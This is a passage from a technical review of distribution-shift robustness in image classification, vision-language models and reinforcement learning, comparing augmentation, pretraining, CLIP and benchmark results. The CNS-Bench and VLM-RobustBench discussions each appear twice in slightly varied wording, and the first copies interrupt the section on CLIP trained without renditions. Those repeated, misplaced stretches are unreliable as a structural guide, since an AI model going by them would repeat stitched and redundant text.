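When models were trained from scratch, all four augmentations beat the baseline by between 6.6 and 9.0 points. The specialized algorithms were much less reliable. Jeon and colleagues tested 12 of them (counting two variants of one algorithm separately), and six beat the baseline from scratch, but only three did after pretraining. PnD fell from 5.7 points above the baseline to 3.9 below it. The evidence that gains carry over therefore comes largely from augmentation and pretraining.

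Even for augmentation, some of the gain is unrelated to distribution shift. All four augmentations also improved the ResNet18 when its training data had the same uniform distribution as the test data. A network can easily memorize so few training images, and altered copies make this harder, which would raise accuracy under any shift. The results for networks trained from scratch fit this explanation, since accuracy on the controlled datasets fell as the ResNets got larger, from 62.43% for ResNet18 to 56.98% for ResNet101.

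The seven types of single and combined shift are also not independent tests. Four include a spurious correlation, and adding another shift to the correlation hardly changed average accuracy. A method that reduces reliance on the correlated attribute will therefore probably help on all four.

### The real-world datasets

Jeon and colleagues report that heuristic augmentation performed best overall on both synthetic and real-world data. Their real-world averages support this only for pretrained models, and even among those, a vision transformer (ViT) without any of the four augmentations had the best result. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

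| Method | iWildCam, scratch | fMoW, scratch | Camelyon17, scratch | Average, scratch | iWildCam, pretrained | fMoW, pretrained | Camelyon17, pretrained | Average, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 51.77 | 27.13 | 82.83 | 53.91 | 59.50 | 41.08 | 84.35 | 61.64 |
| ResNet50 | 53.35 | 28.55 | 75.85 | 52.58 | 66.75 | 49.75 | 86.78 | 67.76 |
| ViT | 51.68 | 23.20 | 76.78 | 50.55 | 69.82 | 51.74 | 91.27 | 70.94 |
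| ImageNet augmentation | 48.21 | 26.16 | 72.08 | 48.82 | 64.17 | 47.32 | 87.95 | 66.48 |
| AugMix | 51.90 | 29.94 | 74.13 | 51.99 | 65.61 | 49.95 | 88.72 | 68.09 |
| RandAugment | 47.49 | 31.12 | 77.21 | 51.94 | 65.14 | 49.48 | 90.24 | 68.29 |
| AutoAugment | 51.57 | 31.64 | 73.23 | 52.15 | 70.19 | 50.13 | 90.56 | 70.29 |
| SagNet | 54.67 | 29.53 | 78.62 | 54.27 | 69.83 | 49.32 | 81.10 | 66.75 |
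| L2D | 47.78 | 23.90 | 86.32 | 52.67 | 64.09 | 45.65 | 94.85 | 68.20 |

With training from scratch, AutoAugment averaged 52.15%, slightly better than the other three augmentations, and ResNet18 averaged 53.91%. With pretraining, AutoAugment averaged 70.29% and the ViT 70.94%. The published margin of error on each of these last two averages is about 1.6 points, so neither is clearly better.

The size of AutoAugment's gain or loss depends on which ResNet is the right baseline. Jeon and colleagues name ResNet18 as the common network for the controlled datasets. But on iWildCam, the augmentations used 11,640 MiB of memory, the same as a plain ResNet50, while a plain ResNet18 used 3,274 MiB. The augmentations therefore probably ran on a ResNet50 there, and perhaps on all the real-world data. Measured against ResNet50, AutoAugment's average loss when training from scratch shrinks from 1.8 points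 to 0.4, and its gain after pretraining from 8.7 points to 2.5. On Camelyon17, most of its apparent 9.6-point loss when training from scratch would be due to the network, because ResNet50 was 7.0 points worse than ResNet18.

Whichever baseline is right, the best method changed with the dataset. Among models trained from scratch, SagNet was best on iWildCam, AutoAugment on fMoW and L2D on Camelyon17. After pretraining, AutoAugment was best on iWildCam, the ViT on fMoW and L2D on Camelyon17. L2D is also an exception to the claim that gains carry over. With and without pretraining, it was best on Camelyon17 but did worse than ResNet50 on the other two datasets. The datasets differ in their tasks and images as well as their shifts, so the results do not show which difference made L2D fail.

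Pretraining was far more consistent, raising accuracy in 59 of the 60 combinations of method and real-world dataset. The exception was PnD on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell from 83.81% to 79.69%.

### One augmentation can address all three shifts

Gains may carry over between types of shift because the same attribute is involved each time. If an augmentation could give every training shape a random colour, with all colours equally likely, it would correct three types of shift in colour. It would correct a spurious correlation because colour would no longer predict shape, a low-data drift because rare colours would no longer be rare, and an unseen-attribute shift because missing colours would appear in training.

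Real augmentations only approximate this, but they suit the design of the controlled experiments. In dSprites and Shapes3D, the shifted attributes are object colour, background colour and size. Colour operations alter both colours, and random crops with rescaling alter size. This agrees with Wiles and colleagues' conclusion that an augmentation works when it describes the attribute that shifts. Their results differed by attribute, while Jeon and colleagues averaged over attributes and compared types of shift.

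On this account, an augmentation's gains should carry over from a spurious correlation in colour to a missing colour, but not necessarily from colour to camera location. The weaker results on real-world data for models trained from scratch are consistent with that. The account is still a conjecture, because Jeon and colleagues did not test each augmentation operation against each attribute.

Colour changes had reduced accuracy on Camelyon17 in the earlier study, and three of the four augmentations did worse than ResNet50 when trained from scratch. After pretraining, all four did better than ResNet50. Pretraining should not have reversed the augmentations' effect if they simply destroyed the colour differences that identify tumours. They may instead have made the task harder to learn from scratch within the limit of 10,000 training steps.

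### Which differences between the studies matter?

The choice of network cannot explain the conflicting conclusions on the simple datasets (dSprites, Shapes3D and SmallNORB), because Wiles and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues both used ResNet18 as the common network there. Pretraining that network does matter, as the reversal of PnD's gain shows.

Which method ranks first depends partly on which methods are compared. The later study does not include DANN, JTT or CycleGAN, the learned augmentation that did best under spurious correlation in the earlier study. Heuristic augmentation could therefore come first without beating CycleGAN. Nobody has reported how CycleGAN would do in the later setup, where 65 training images might be too few for it to learn to change colours reliably.

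The studies also handled counterexamples to the spurious correlation differently. Jeon and colleagues always used 1%. On Shapes3D, 1% of 65 images is less than one image, so there can hardly have been more than one counterexample. Four shapes and four colours give 12 unusual combinations, and at least 11 of them must have had no images. GroupDRO and other reweighting methods therefore had almost no counterexamples to give more weight to.

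The earlier study varied the number of counterexamples, and the weighted resampling in its baseline already gave some protection against the correlation. The later study's baseline appears to be ordinary ERM, so gains over it may be easier to achieve, although no experiment has compared the two baselines directly.

Testing a single level of correlation is itself a limitation. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage under one degree of shift may not hold under a slightly stronger shift of the same type. The methods may therefore rank differently at 0.1% or 10% counterexamples than they do at 1%.

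Averaging can also make results look consistent. The hidden subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found make this plausible, but they compared trained models, not robustness methods. The later study's separate real-world results provide more direct evidence, since the average hides L2D's losses on two datasets.

Two disagreements are harder to explain. One is about heuristic augmentation under low-data drift. It did poorly on the earlier study's smaller training sets, which had at least 1,000 images by default, but Jeon and colleagues found it highly effective with sets of 49 to 1,600 images. They also tried three sizes each for Shapes3D and CelebA, with the largest about three times the smallest, and found similar overall trends, so the number of images alone does not seem to explain the difference. The augmentation settings or the weighted resampling in the earlier study could be responsible,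 but these are guesses.

The two studies also disagree about pretraining. It did not always help on Camelyon17 or iWildCam in the earlier study, but in the later one it raised a ResNet50's accuracy by 10.9 points on Camelyon17 and 13.4 points on iWildCam. The limit of 10,000 training steps may have left the networks without pretrained weights undertrained, which would inflate the benefit of pretraining. Jeon and colleagues do not report a comparison with longer training that could confirm this.

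The later study conflicts less with Ye and colleagues, who placed SagNet and GroupDRO on opposite sides of their division between diversity shift and correlation shift. In the later study's controlled averages, both methods were within 1.3 points of the baseline, and differences that small are weak evidence for or against the division.

The controlled experiments also don't include renditions or photographs from new countries, the shifts on which Hendrycks and colleagues found such different results for augmentation. Corruptions appear only in a supplementary experiment on CelebA. The closest match to a geographic shift is fMoW, where AutoAugment beat ResNet50 by 3.1 points when trained from scratch and by 0.4 after pretraining. These gains are small, like the results on French storefronts.

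### Average gains with a changing winner

Separate experiments confirm that several methods can beat ERM on average while the best one changes from task to task. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) built hundreds of small tasks with varying amounts of spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and label imbalance, often in combination. For each task, they trained a last layer on top of a pretrained network with ERM, GroupDRO and three other methods. Oversampling repeats images from rare groups, undersampling discards images from common ones, and logit adjustment makes the classifier separate rare groups by a wider margin.

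The table shows average error on the worst group in per cent, so lower is better. The MetaShift tasks are to tell cats from dogs in photographs taken indoors or outdoors. CLIP is a network pretrained on images with captions.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on every task | 57.8 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.6 |
| GroupDRO on every task | 52.5 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 33.4 |
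| Oversampling on every task | 52.4 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 33.2 |
| Undersampling on every task | 49.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 28.3 |
| Logit adjustment on every task | 53.1 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Best method for each task | 44.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.5 |

All four alternatives beat ERM in every column, which fits the claim that a useful method tends to help across a range of shifts. Yet choosing the best method for each task lowered the error by 3.5 to 5.1 points compared with the best single method.

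Chance accounts for part of that further gain, because the lowest of five noisy results will look good even if the methods are equally effective. But Jiang and Teney also chose a method for each new task from properties of its training data, before seeing any results. Their choices gave an error of 47.7% on CelebA with ResNet18, compared with 49.8% when they used undersampling on every task, so some of the differences between tasks are predictable.

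These experiments cover only ERM and four methods that adjust for group imbalance, and none of the tasks has an attribute value missing from training by design. They therefore do not test whether the gains from augmentation carry over to unseen attributes.

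## Has pretraining on web-scale data produced a winner?

Pretraining on web-scale data has raised accuracy on many shifts, but it has not produced a model that is best on all of them. Most of the gain on renditions depends on having renditions in the pretraining data. Large models have also become better at recognizing objects under distortions that are rare on the web, but the improvement varies widely by distortion. Without further training, the general-purpose models of 2024 did poorly on satellite and tissue images.

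### CLIP and the data it learned from

The strongest reason to expect a winner was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It combines an image network with a text network, and both learn from a vast collection of images with captions. Training pulls the feature vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a new image x, CLIP compares it with a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest one:

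$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; w_c^{\top} \varphi(x)$$

Here φ(x) is the image's feature vector, and w_c is the text vector for label c, scaled to length 1. This procedure, called zero-shot classification, needs no training images for the task.

Networks trained on ImageNet photographs had performed poorly on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches. CLIP did far better on such test sets. Its success could have come from the captions, the training objective, the number of images or the kind of images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these explanations in 2022 and found that the kind of images mattered most, according to a summary by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicts), even when their architectures and training objectives differed.

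That result did not show which property of the training images mattered. CLIP might have learned more general features from more varied photographs, or it might have seen many pictures like those in the test sets.

### Training CLIP without renditions

The second possibility is the objection that also applied to the Instagram-pretrained network. Drawings are not a shift for a network that has already seen millions of them, and neither are blur and compression, which are common on the web. This matters to someone who wants to know how well the model will work on a kind of image missing from its training data, but not to someone who just needs a model for drawings, since it works on those either way.

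In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 shifts, each at five severities. Eight shifts are style changes, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather or dust effects.

They produced the images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. For each class and shift, they trained a small set of weight changes, Δθ, that adds the shift to a picture. The generator then uses the weights

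$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\Delta\theta$$

where θ is the original set of weights and s controls the severity. A small s adds a little snow, for example, and a large s covers the scene. The changes act only in the later steps of generation, after the layout of the picture has formed, so the object mostly keeps its shape and position. A filter removed pictures in which the object was no longer recognizable.

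A standard ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures on mild versions of the painting style, but more on strong versions. The ranking for the cartoon style stayed the same at every severity. A benchmark with a single level of "painting" could therefore make the ViT look more or less robust than the other architectures, depending on which level its designers chose.

VMamba, a newer architecture that is neither convolutional nor a transformer, lost the least accuracy on average across all shifts and severities. Its loss was 57% of AlexNet's, compared with 61% for DeiT3, 69% for the convolutional ConvNeXt and 93% for the standard ViT. DeiT3 and the standard ViT are both transformers and differ mainly in how they were trained, so a comparison of transformers with convolutional networks would depend heavily on the choice of transformer.

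More pretraining data helped, but the training method mattered more. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K reduced the standard ViT's loss from 93% to 72% of AlexNet's, while DINO, which learns from images without labels, reduced it to 64% using only the standard ImageNet.

The images are synthetic, so these differences may not carry over exactly to real snow or real paintings. Using a generator to add a shift can also change other things the generator associates with that shift. This is a bigger problem for the size of the losses than for the reversal on paintings, where all the classifiers were tested on the same images.

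*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 corruption settings. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two test sets. MMBench depends heavily on the picture, and the nine models in the main comparison lost an average of 46.7 points without it. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects, they lost only 11.9.

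How bad a corruption looks to a person poorly predicted how much it lowered the models' scores. On MMBench, a severe loss of brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild glass blur, which distorts fine local structure, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. Saxena and colleagues suspect that changes to local structure disturb the patches these models divide an image into, but they did not test this directly.

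The most robust model differed between the test sets. Relative to a reference model, Qwen3-VL-30B made the fewest errors on corrupted MMBench images. InternVL3.5-14B made the fewest on corrupted MMMU-Pro images, although it came seventh of nine on MMBench. Each winner also had the highest accuracy on that test set's clean images, so the difference in winner may have more to do with the questions than with the corruptions.

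Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the objection by removing renditions from the training data. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, with near-duplicates removed. They labelled 19,000 of the images by hand and used most of these labels to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were correctly classified, which yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to remove misplaced images from the test sets.

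They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but almost equally accurate on photographs. The training sets were the same size, so the number of images cannot explain the difference. The relative gap was about the same in smaller experiments, down to 4 million images, so adding photographs did not close it within that range. It is unknown whether billions of photographs would.

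An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers seemed to show the opposite, because CLIP still did well after they removed training images that closely resembled those in the test sets. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, and a network can evidently learn from some sketches how to recognize others that aren't near-copies.

The photograph-only model still got 17.8% of the renditions right, far more than it would by guessing, so a model can learn something about drawings from photographs. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On test sets of unusual photographs, such as ObjectNet, the photograph-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so exposure to renditions doesn't explain CLIP's results on those sets. Exposure to photographs with odd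 viewpoints or backgrounds might explain them, but the experiment did not remove such photographs.

### New distortions that are rare on the web

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses distortions that web collections are unlikely to contain, instead of removing images from the training data. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it with short vertical lines. The others shift parts of the image sideways as in a digital glitch, brighten and darken alternate squares, or cover the object with geometric shapes or with small patches from other photographs ("stickers"). Each distortion has five strengths. The task has 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

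These pictures were further from LAION than Hendrycks and Dietterich's simulated corruptions were, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The measure relies on CLIP's features, but the accuracies also suggest a difference, since models that did well on the older corruptions had widely varying scores on the new ones.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. The two EVA models are large transformers whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images, and the CLIP model had further training on labelled images.

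| Classifier | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Brightness squares | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| EVA-02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
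| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |

All five large models beat the ResNet-50 on every distortion. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that large models are robust only to what they have already seen. But their advantage varied widely. EVA-G led the ResNet-50 by 74 points on brightness squares and by 21 on mosaics. The models also differ in size and architecture, so pretraining data alone may not explain these gains.

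No model was best on all six distortions. EVA-02-L led on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, EVA-G on shapes and stickers, and CLIP on brightness squares. Li and colleagues suggest that training models to fill in hidden parts of images helps them when something covers the object. If so, pretraining, like augmentation, helps most when the training task is similar to the shift.

More web data did not guarantee a better result. A medium-sized transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K averaged 47.1%, while one of similar size pretrained on LAION averaged 36.4% and did worse on five of the six distortions. The LAION model divides its images into coarser patches, which may explain part of the gap.

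Training another CLIP-based transformer on the distortions themselves, using 336,000 distorted images, raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, but the model had lacked experience with such images.

High accuracy on these images can also depend on cues that would fail elsewhere. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly, probably by using the visible background. Relying on the background helps when the object is hidden but would hurt if the object were in an unusual place.

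### Do the rankings settle after fine-tuning?

Many users fine-tune a pretrained network, training it further on images from their own task, rather than rely on zero-shot classification. Two studies from 2022 compared pretrained networks after fine-tuning. Their pretraining sets were much smaller than LAION, but their tasks included specialized ones such as detecting tumours and classifying satellite images.

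Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They used 36 datasets from ten tasks to form 172 pairs of a training set and a shifted test set. They also varied the augmentation, the number of training images, and whether they retrained the whole network or only its last layer. They trained more than 31,000 networks.

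Wenzel and colleagues found no method that was superior in every setting, though some were better on average. DeiT, a transformer with an improved training procedure, had the lowest average error on shifted data, 36.4%, and DenseNet, a convolutional network, had the highest, 44.3%. Augmentation with RandAugment or AugMix raised accuracy overall, especially when training images were scarce. But on some pairs of datasets, networks with almost the same in-distribution accuracy had very different accuracies under shift, and their order seemed largely random from one pair to the next. Fine-tuning the whole network was usually better than retraining only the last layer when data was plentiful, but with ten images per class, retraining only the last layer was better on 40% of the tasks.

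They never found that higher in-distribution accuracy went systematically with lower accuracy under shift. On some pairs of datasets the two rose together, and on others they were unrelated or every model failed on the shifted data. Improving a model's in-distribution accuracy was therefore a reasonable way to try to improve its accuracy under shift, though not a reliable one.

In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) varied the pretraining. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets and evaluated 1,330 models. The table shows results for five of the networks after ordinary training (ERM) with augmentation. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images and the standard ImageNet about 1.3 million. MAE pretrains a network without labels by having it reconstruct hidden parts of images.

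| Pretrained network | Waterbirds, worst group | fMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, new hospital | iWildCam, new cameras (F1) | DomainNet, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.7 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K | 82.9 | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 | 49.8 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 76.3 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | 88.5 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 | 47.4 |
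| ViT, MAE on ImageNet | 81.7 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 | 43.6 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for iWildCam, where the score is F1 averaged over species. The F1 for a species combines the share of its images that the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species.

The larger pretraining set improved the ResNet-50's results on all five datasets, by 2 to 9 points. For the ViT, the same change added 12 points on Waterbirds, where the shift is a spurious correlation, but made almost no difference on iWildCam and DomainNet.

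The best network also depended on the dataset. MAE was best on satellite images (fMoW) and worst of the five on wildlife photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that satellite and tissue images are dense with detail and have no main object, which suits a network that has learned to reconstruct patches. Recognizing an animal may depend more on features learned from object labels. If so, a network's rank may depend on the kind of image as well as the type of shift.

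The choice of training algorithm still mattered with good pretraining. Averaged over the seven networks, GroupDRO was the best algorithm on Waterbirds, with 88.0% compared with 82.5% for ERM with ordinary augmentation. On iWildCam it was by far the worst, with an F1 of 18.0 compared with 35.4 for ERM. Stronger augmentation had mixed effects. GroupMix, which blends pairs of images and gives small groups more weight, scored 86.3% on Waterbirds but 1.6 points lower than ordinary augmentation on DomainNet.

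### Rankings that change with severity

Even for a single type of shift, the ranking of models can depend on how strong the shift is. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 shifts, each at five severities. Eight are style changes, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather or dust effects.

They produced the images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. For each class and shift, they trained a small set of weight changes, Δθ, that adds the shift to a picture. The generator then uses the weights

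$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\Delta\theta$$

where θ is the original set of weights and s controls the severity. A small s adds a little snow, for example, and a large s covers the scene. The changes do not act in the first quarter of the generation steps, when the layout of the picture forms, so the object mostly keeps its shape and position. A filter removed pictures that no longer showed the right class.

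On mild versions of the painting style, a standard ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures, but on strong versions it fell behind. For the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every severity. A benchmark that tests only one level of painting style could therefore make the ViT look more or less robust than the other architectures, depending on which level its designers chose.

VMamba, a newer architecture that is neither convolutional nor a transformer, lost the least accuracy on average across all shifts and severities. Its loss was 57% of AlexNet's, compared with 61% for DeiT3, 69% for the convolutional ConvNeXt and 93% for the standard ViT. DeiT3 and the standard ViT are both transformers and differ mainly in their training, so a comparison of transformers with convolutional networks would depend heavily on which transformer it used.

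More pretraining data helped, but the training method could matter more. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K reduced the standard ViT's loss from 93% to 72% of AlexNet's. DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, reduced it to 64% using only the standard ImageNet dataset.

Because the images are synthetic, these differences may not carry over exactly to real snow or real paintings. When a generator adds a shift, it can also change other things it associates with that shift.

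### Zero-shot models on specialized images

Jeon and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on any of the datasets. CLIP picks the label most similar to the image, while the others, including GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, answer a question about the image. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent with its best prompt, next to that of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on each dataset.

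| Model | iWildCam (wildlife) | fMoW (satellite) | Camelyon17 (tissue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 13.7 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6 | 16.3 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.4 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 25.6 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned ViT | 69.8 | 51.7 | 91.3 |

GPT-4o did far better than CLIP on wildlife images but only slightly better on satellite images, where it had half the accuracy of the fine-tuned ViT. On tissue images, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy, its smaller version did better than GPT-4o. These results are for 2024 models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

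On the five controlled datasets of shapes, toys, faces and clothes, the large CLIP model averaged 86.2% zero-shot, about the same as AutoAugment, the best of the methods that trained on them (85.9%). Whether training on the available data worked better than using a zero-shot model depended on the type of shift. When the shift included a spurious correlation, most of the other methods did worse than the zero-shot models, even with ImageNet pretraining. A zero-shot model never trains on the skewed training set, so it cannot learn the spurious correlation from it. Under low-data drift, unseen-attribute shift or both together, most of the other methods did better.

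A model can get a low zero-shot score even when it can recognize what is in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 identified 49.0% of the shapes in dSprites with one prompt and 86.4% with another. GPT-4o may have misunderstood the labels in the two-way clothing task, where it scored about 50% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.3%.

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) reports zero-shot results for BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model for biology, on 546 camera traps. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Specialized pretraining can thus make a model good enough for many locations without making it reliable everywhere.

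### Corrupted images in 2026

Recent vision-language models also handle some corruptions much better than others. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 corruption settings, using multiple-choice questions from MMBench and MMMU-Pro. MMBench depends heavily on the picture. Without it, the nine models in the main comparison lost an average of 46.7 points, compared with 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects.

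How bad a corruption looks to a person did not reliably predict how much it lowered the models' scores. On MMBench, a severe loss of brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild glass blur, which disturbs fine local structure, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. Saxena and colleagues suspect that changes like blurring and flipping disrupt the patches these models divide an image into, but they did not test this directly.

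The most robust model differed between the test sets. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest error on corrupted MMBench images, and InternVL3.5-14B had the lowest on MMMU-Pro, although it came seventh of nine on MMBench. Each winner also had the highest accuracy on that test set's clean images, so the difference in ranking may have more to do with the questions than with the corruptions.

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) reports that clean accuracy did not reliably predict robustness to blur, rotation, low contrast and cropping on chemistry and mathematics questions. Its robustness score counts changes in the models' confidence and in the variety of their answers, as well as lost accuracy.

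Larger models were not necessarily more robust. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the smallest and largest Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 5 of the 133 settings. Each of the nine models lost between 26 and 34 points under its worst corruption. The most damaging settings, which resample or warp the image, were largely the same for all nine, so switching from one of these models to another would help little.

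## Does the pattern hold outside image classification?

The pattern holds most clearly in reinforcement learning, where robust methods beat standard ones on average but the best method changes with the kind of shift. In one test with a simulated robot hand, the method that handled new colours best did worse than two others when the camera changed, even though those two had failed almost completely on the new colours. For tabular data and text, large comparisons found no method that consistently beat the ordinary baselines, but those comparisons were not designed to test whether the best method changes with the type of shift.

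### Where a shift can enter a reinforcement-learning system

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as a robot's joint angles or a camera image, chooses an action and gets a reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, an agent's mistakes affect what it observes next, as when a robot misjudges one step and starts the next off balance.

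In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues distinguish six kinds of shift by where they enter this loop.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent perceives | A noisy or biased sensor |
| Action | The command that reaches the motors | A motor that overshoots |
| Dynamics | How the world responds to the same action | Different gravity or friction, or a sudden push |
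| Reward or cost | The feedback during training | Noisy rewards |
| Latency | The timing of sensing and acting | A command that arrives 8 milliseconds late |
| Task meaning | The appearance of the scene or the place of the goal | New lighting, or a target 25 cm away from its usual place |

Robust reinforcement learning in its classical form looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P)$$

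J is the expected total reward under dynamics P, and 𝒫 is a set of possible dynamics. GroupDRO has the same structure and a similar limit, because the guarantee covers only what is in the set.

Most of the methods approximate this idea for one kind of shift. Domain randomization (DR) varies the simulator's physics from one training episode to the next. ATLA trains the agent alongside an adversary that distorts its observations, and ATLA-SA adds a memory of the last 100 steps and a penalty on policies that react strongly to small distortions. These online methods learn by acting in the environment. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, and some use it to train a model of the environment's dynamics that generates more experience.

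### An average gain, mostly under changed physics

The library contains 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. Chen and colleagues tested them under 273 perturbation configurations, each a particular disturbance at a particular strength. The main comparison used 220 of those configurations, with 14 robust and six standard algorithms controlling simulated robots and vehicles or navigating mazes. They scaled the scores so that 100 is a fixed reference for each task, often an expert's result, and 0 is usually the result of acting at random.

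As the shift grew stronger, both groups' scores fell, and the lead of robust methods over standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest. These averages are mainly evidence about changes in dynamics, because 212 of the 220 configurations change physical properties such as gravity, friction, wind, motor strength or the robot's body. The other eight interfere with actions. No configuration adds sensor noise or a delay.

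The mildest level was hardly a shift for domain randomization. On the three walking and hopping robots, its DR-SAC version trained with gravity, body and motor strength varying between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values, and the mildest tests set them to exactly 0.9 or 1.1.

Each robust method modifies a standard algorithm, called its base. Some bases are stronger than others, which also explains part of the lead. The table shows each method's gain over its own base, where there is a matching one, and its lead over the average of all six standard algorithms.

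| Kind of method | Gain over its own base | Lead over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, different learning rule | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Online, varied environment | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Offline, different learning rule | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, learned model of the dynamics | +2.5 | +9.8 |

Methods with a learned model have the largest lead over the standard average, but that lead shrinks by three quarters when they are compared with their own base. The 95% interval for the remaining gain runs from −0.3 to +4.9. The gain for altered data is based on a single method. The online gains are more certain, with intervals that stay above 2.8 points.

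### Which shift does each method withstand?

Chen and colleagues tested the kinds of shift separately in another 44 configurations on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, half for online methods and half for offline methods. Among the online methods, DR-SAC was best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, and ATLA-SA-PPO was best under disturbed observations and actions. Someone who expects a robot's motors to be weaker than in the simulator would therefore choose a different method from someone who expects noisy sensors. The best offline method also changed from one shift to another.

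The results of the two leading online methods only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that a method's stated target does not reliably predict where it is strong. DR-SAC was built for changed dynamics and ATLA-SA-PPO for disturbed observations, and each came first on its own target. Their other two wins were on actions and delays, which no method in the library has as its stated target, so stated targets could not have predicted the winner there.

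ATLA-SA-PPO also trained for longer, at about five million steps, compared with two million for the standard algorithm it builds on and one million for DR-SAC. Chen and colleagues kept the number of steps that ATLA-SA-PPO's designers had used. Some of its lead could come from the longer training or from its memory.

Which algorithms did best also depended on the task. Those that reuse old experience generally scored higher on the walking and hopping robots, while those that learn only from recent attempts did better in an online maze task and a car-racing game.

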